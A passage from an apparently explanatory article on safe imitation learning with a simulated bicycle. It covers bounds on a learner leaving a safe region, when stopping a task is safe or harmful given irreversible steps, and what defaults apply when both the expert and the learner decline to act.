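Part of the 2025 result also holds for a helper who abstains, though the argument for this does not come from a published paper. The argument treats leaving K as the catastrophe, and assumes that K is closed under the helper's policy and that the learner starts inside K. The helper's own actions then never cause the catastrophe, and the helper answers every question asked before the learner leaves K. The proof therefore needs the helper's policy only inside K, and it bounds the probability that the learner ever leaves.

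This chance goes to zero as T grows, but for the bicycle it shrinks only at a rate of about T^(−0.05), ignoring a logarithmic factor. The argument also requires the risk of leaving K to change gradually when the learner reuses advice from a nearby state. That is plausible when the bicycle is nearly upright, but much less plausible near the border of K, where a slightly wrong response can turn a wobble into a fall.

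### When it is safe to stop

SeqRejectron's soundness guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the learner stops. *Learning When to Stop* gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a blizzard and pulls over. The simulated bicycle can't pull over, because it moves at constant speed and none of its five actions is a brake. If the learner stops steering, the bicycle will probably fall.

A car needs time and distance to stop. At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 4 seconds and 40 metres. If ice reduces the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 20 seconds and 200 metres. The learner has to steer reliably throughout, in the same conditions that raised its uncertainty about its policy. It should therefore begin braking while it can still complete the stop reliably, which may be well before its validators disagree about ordinary driving.

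Stopping partway through a task on a computer can also do harm. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later. For example, a program that stops after deleting an old set of records, but before saving the new one, leaves things worse than if it had never started. The best time to stop is before the first step the program cannot undo.

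A learner cannot identify a safe stop just by checking that nothing is moving, since a parked car and a fallen bicycle are both at rest. *REVERSAL-BENCH* describes this problem for classifiers that use the order of states to judge whether a change is reversible. Once an object is at rest, successive states are identical, so these classifiers cannot tell harmless rest from being permanently stuck.

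Suppose that carrying on leads to an irreversible failure with probability p, that this failure would lose F points, and that stopping loses S points. The learner should stop if pF > S. With 955 steps left in a bicycle ride, F is 955. If an instructor can catch the bicycle and set it going again within 20 steps, S is 20, so stopping is better whenever p is above about 2%. If nobody is there to catch it and letting go would certainly make it fall, S is also 955, and the learner should try anything that might work.

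### When expert and learner both decline

The environment keeps changing even if the expert refuses to advise and the learner refuses to act. On the bicycle, refusing to act is the same as choosing "do nothing", one of the five actions. The designer therefore has to choose a default in advance. For a car it might be a separate braking program, and for the bicycle it might be the cloned policy's best guess or an attempt to return to familiar states.

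Having more than one expert may also help. Ebtekar and Cohen's learner can turn to any of several mentors when its confidence drops. If mentors could decline, it would run out of advice only where all of them did. Three mentors who each decline 20% of the time would all decline in only 0.8% of cases if their refusals were independent, but they would probably decline in many of the same states, especially hopeless ones.

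These double refusals must be rarer if the learner cannot restart. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to one, and it always ends in permanent failure, a learner that can restart fails in only about one in ten 1,000-step runs. Without restarts, it has practically no chance of lasting a million steps.
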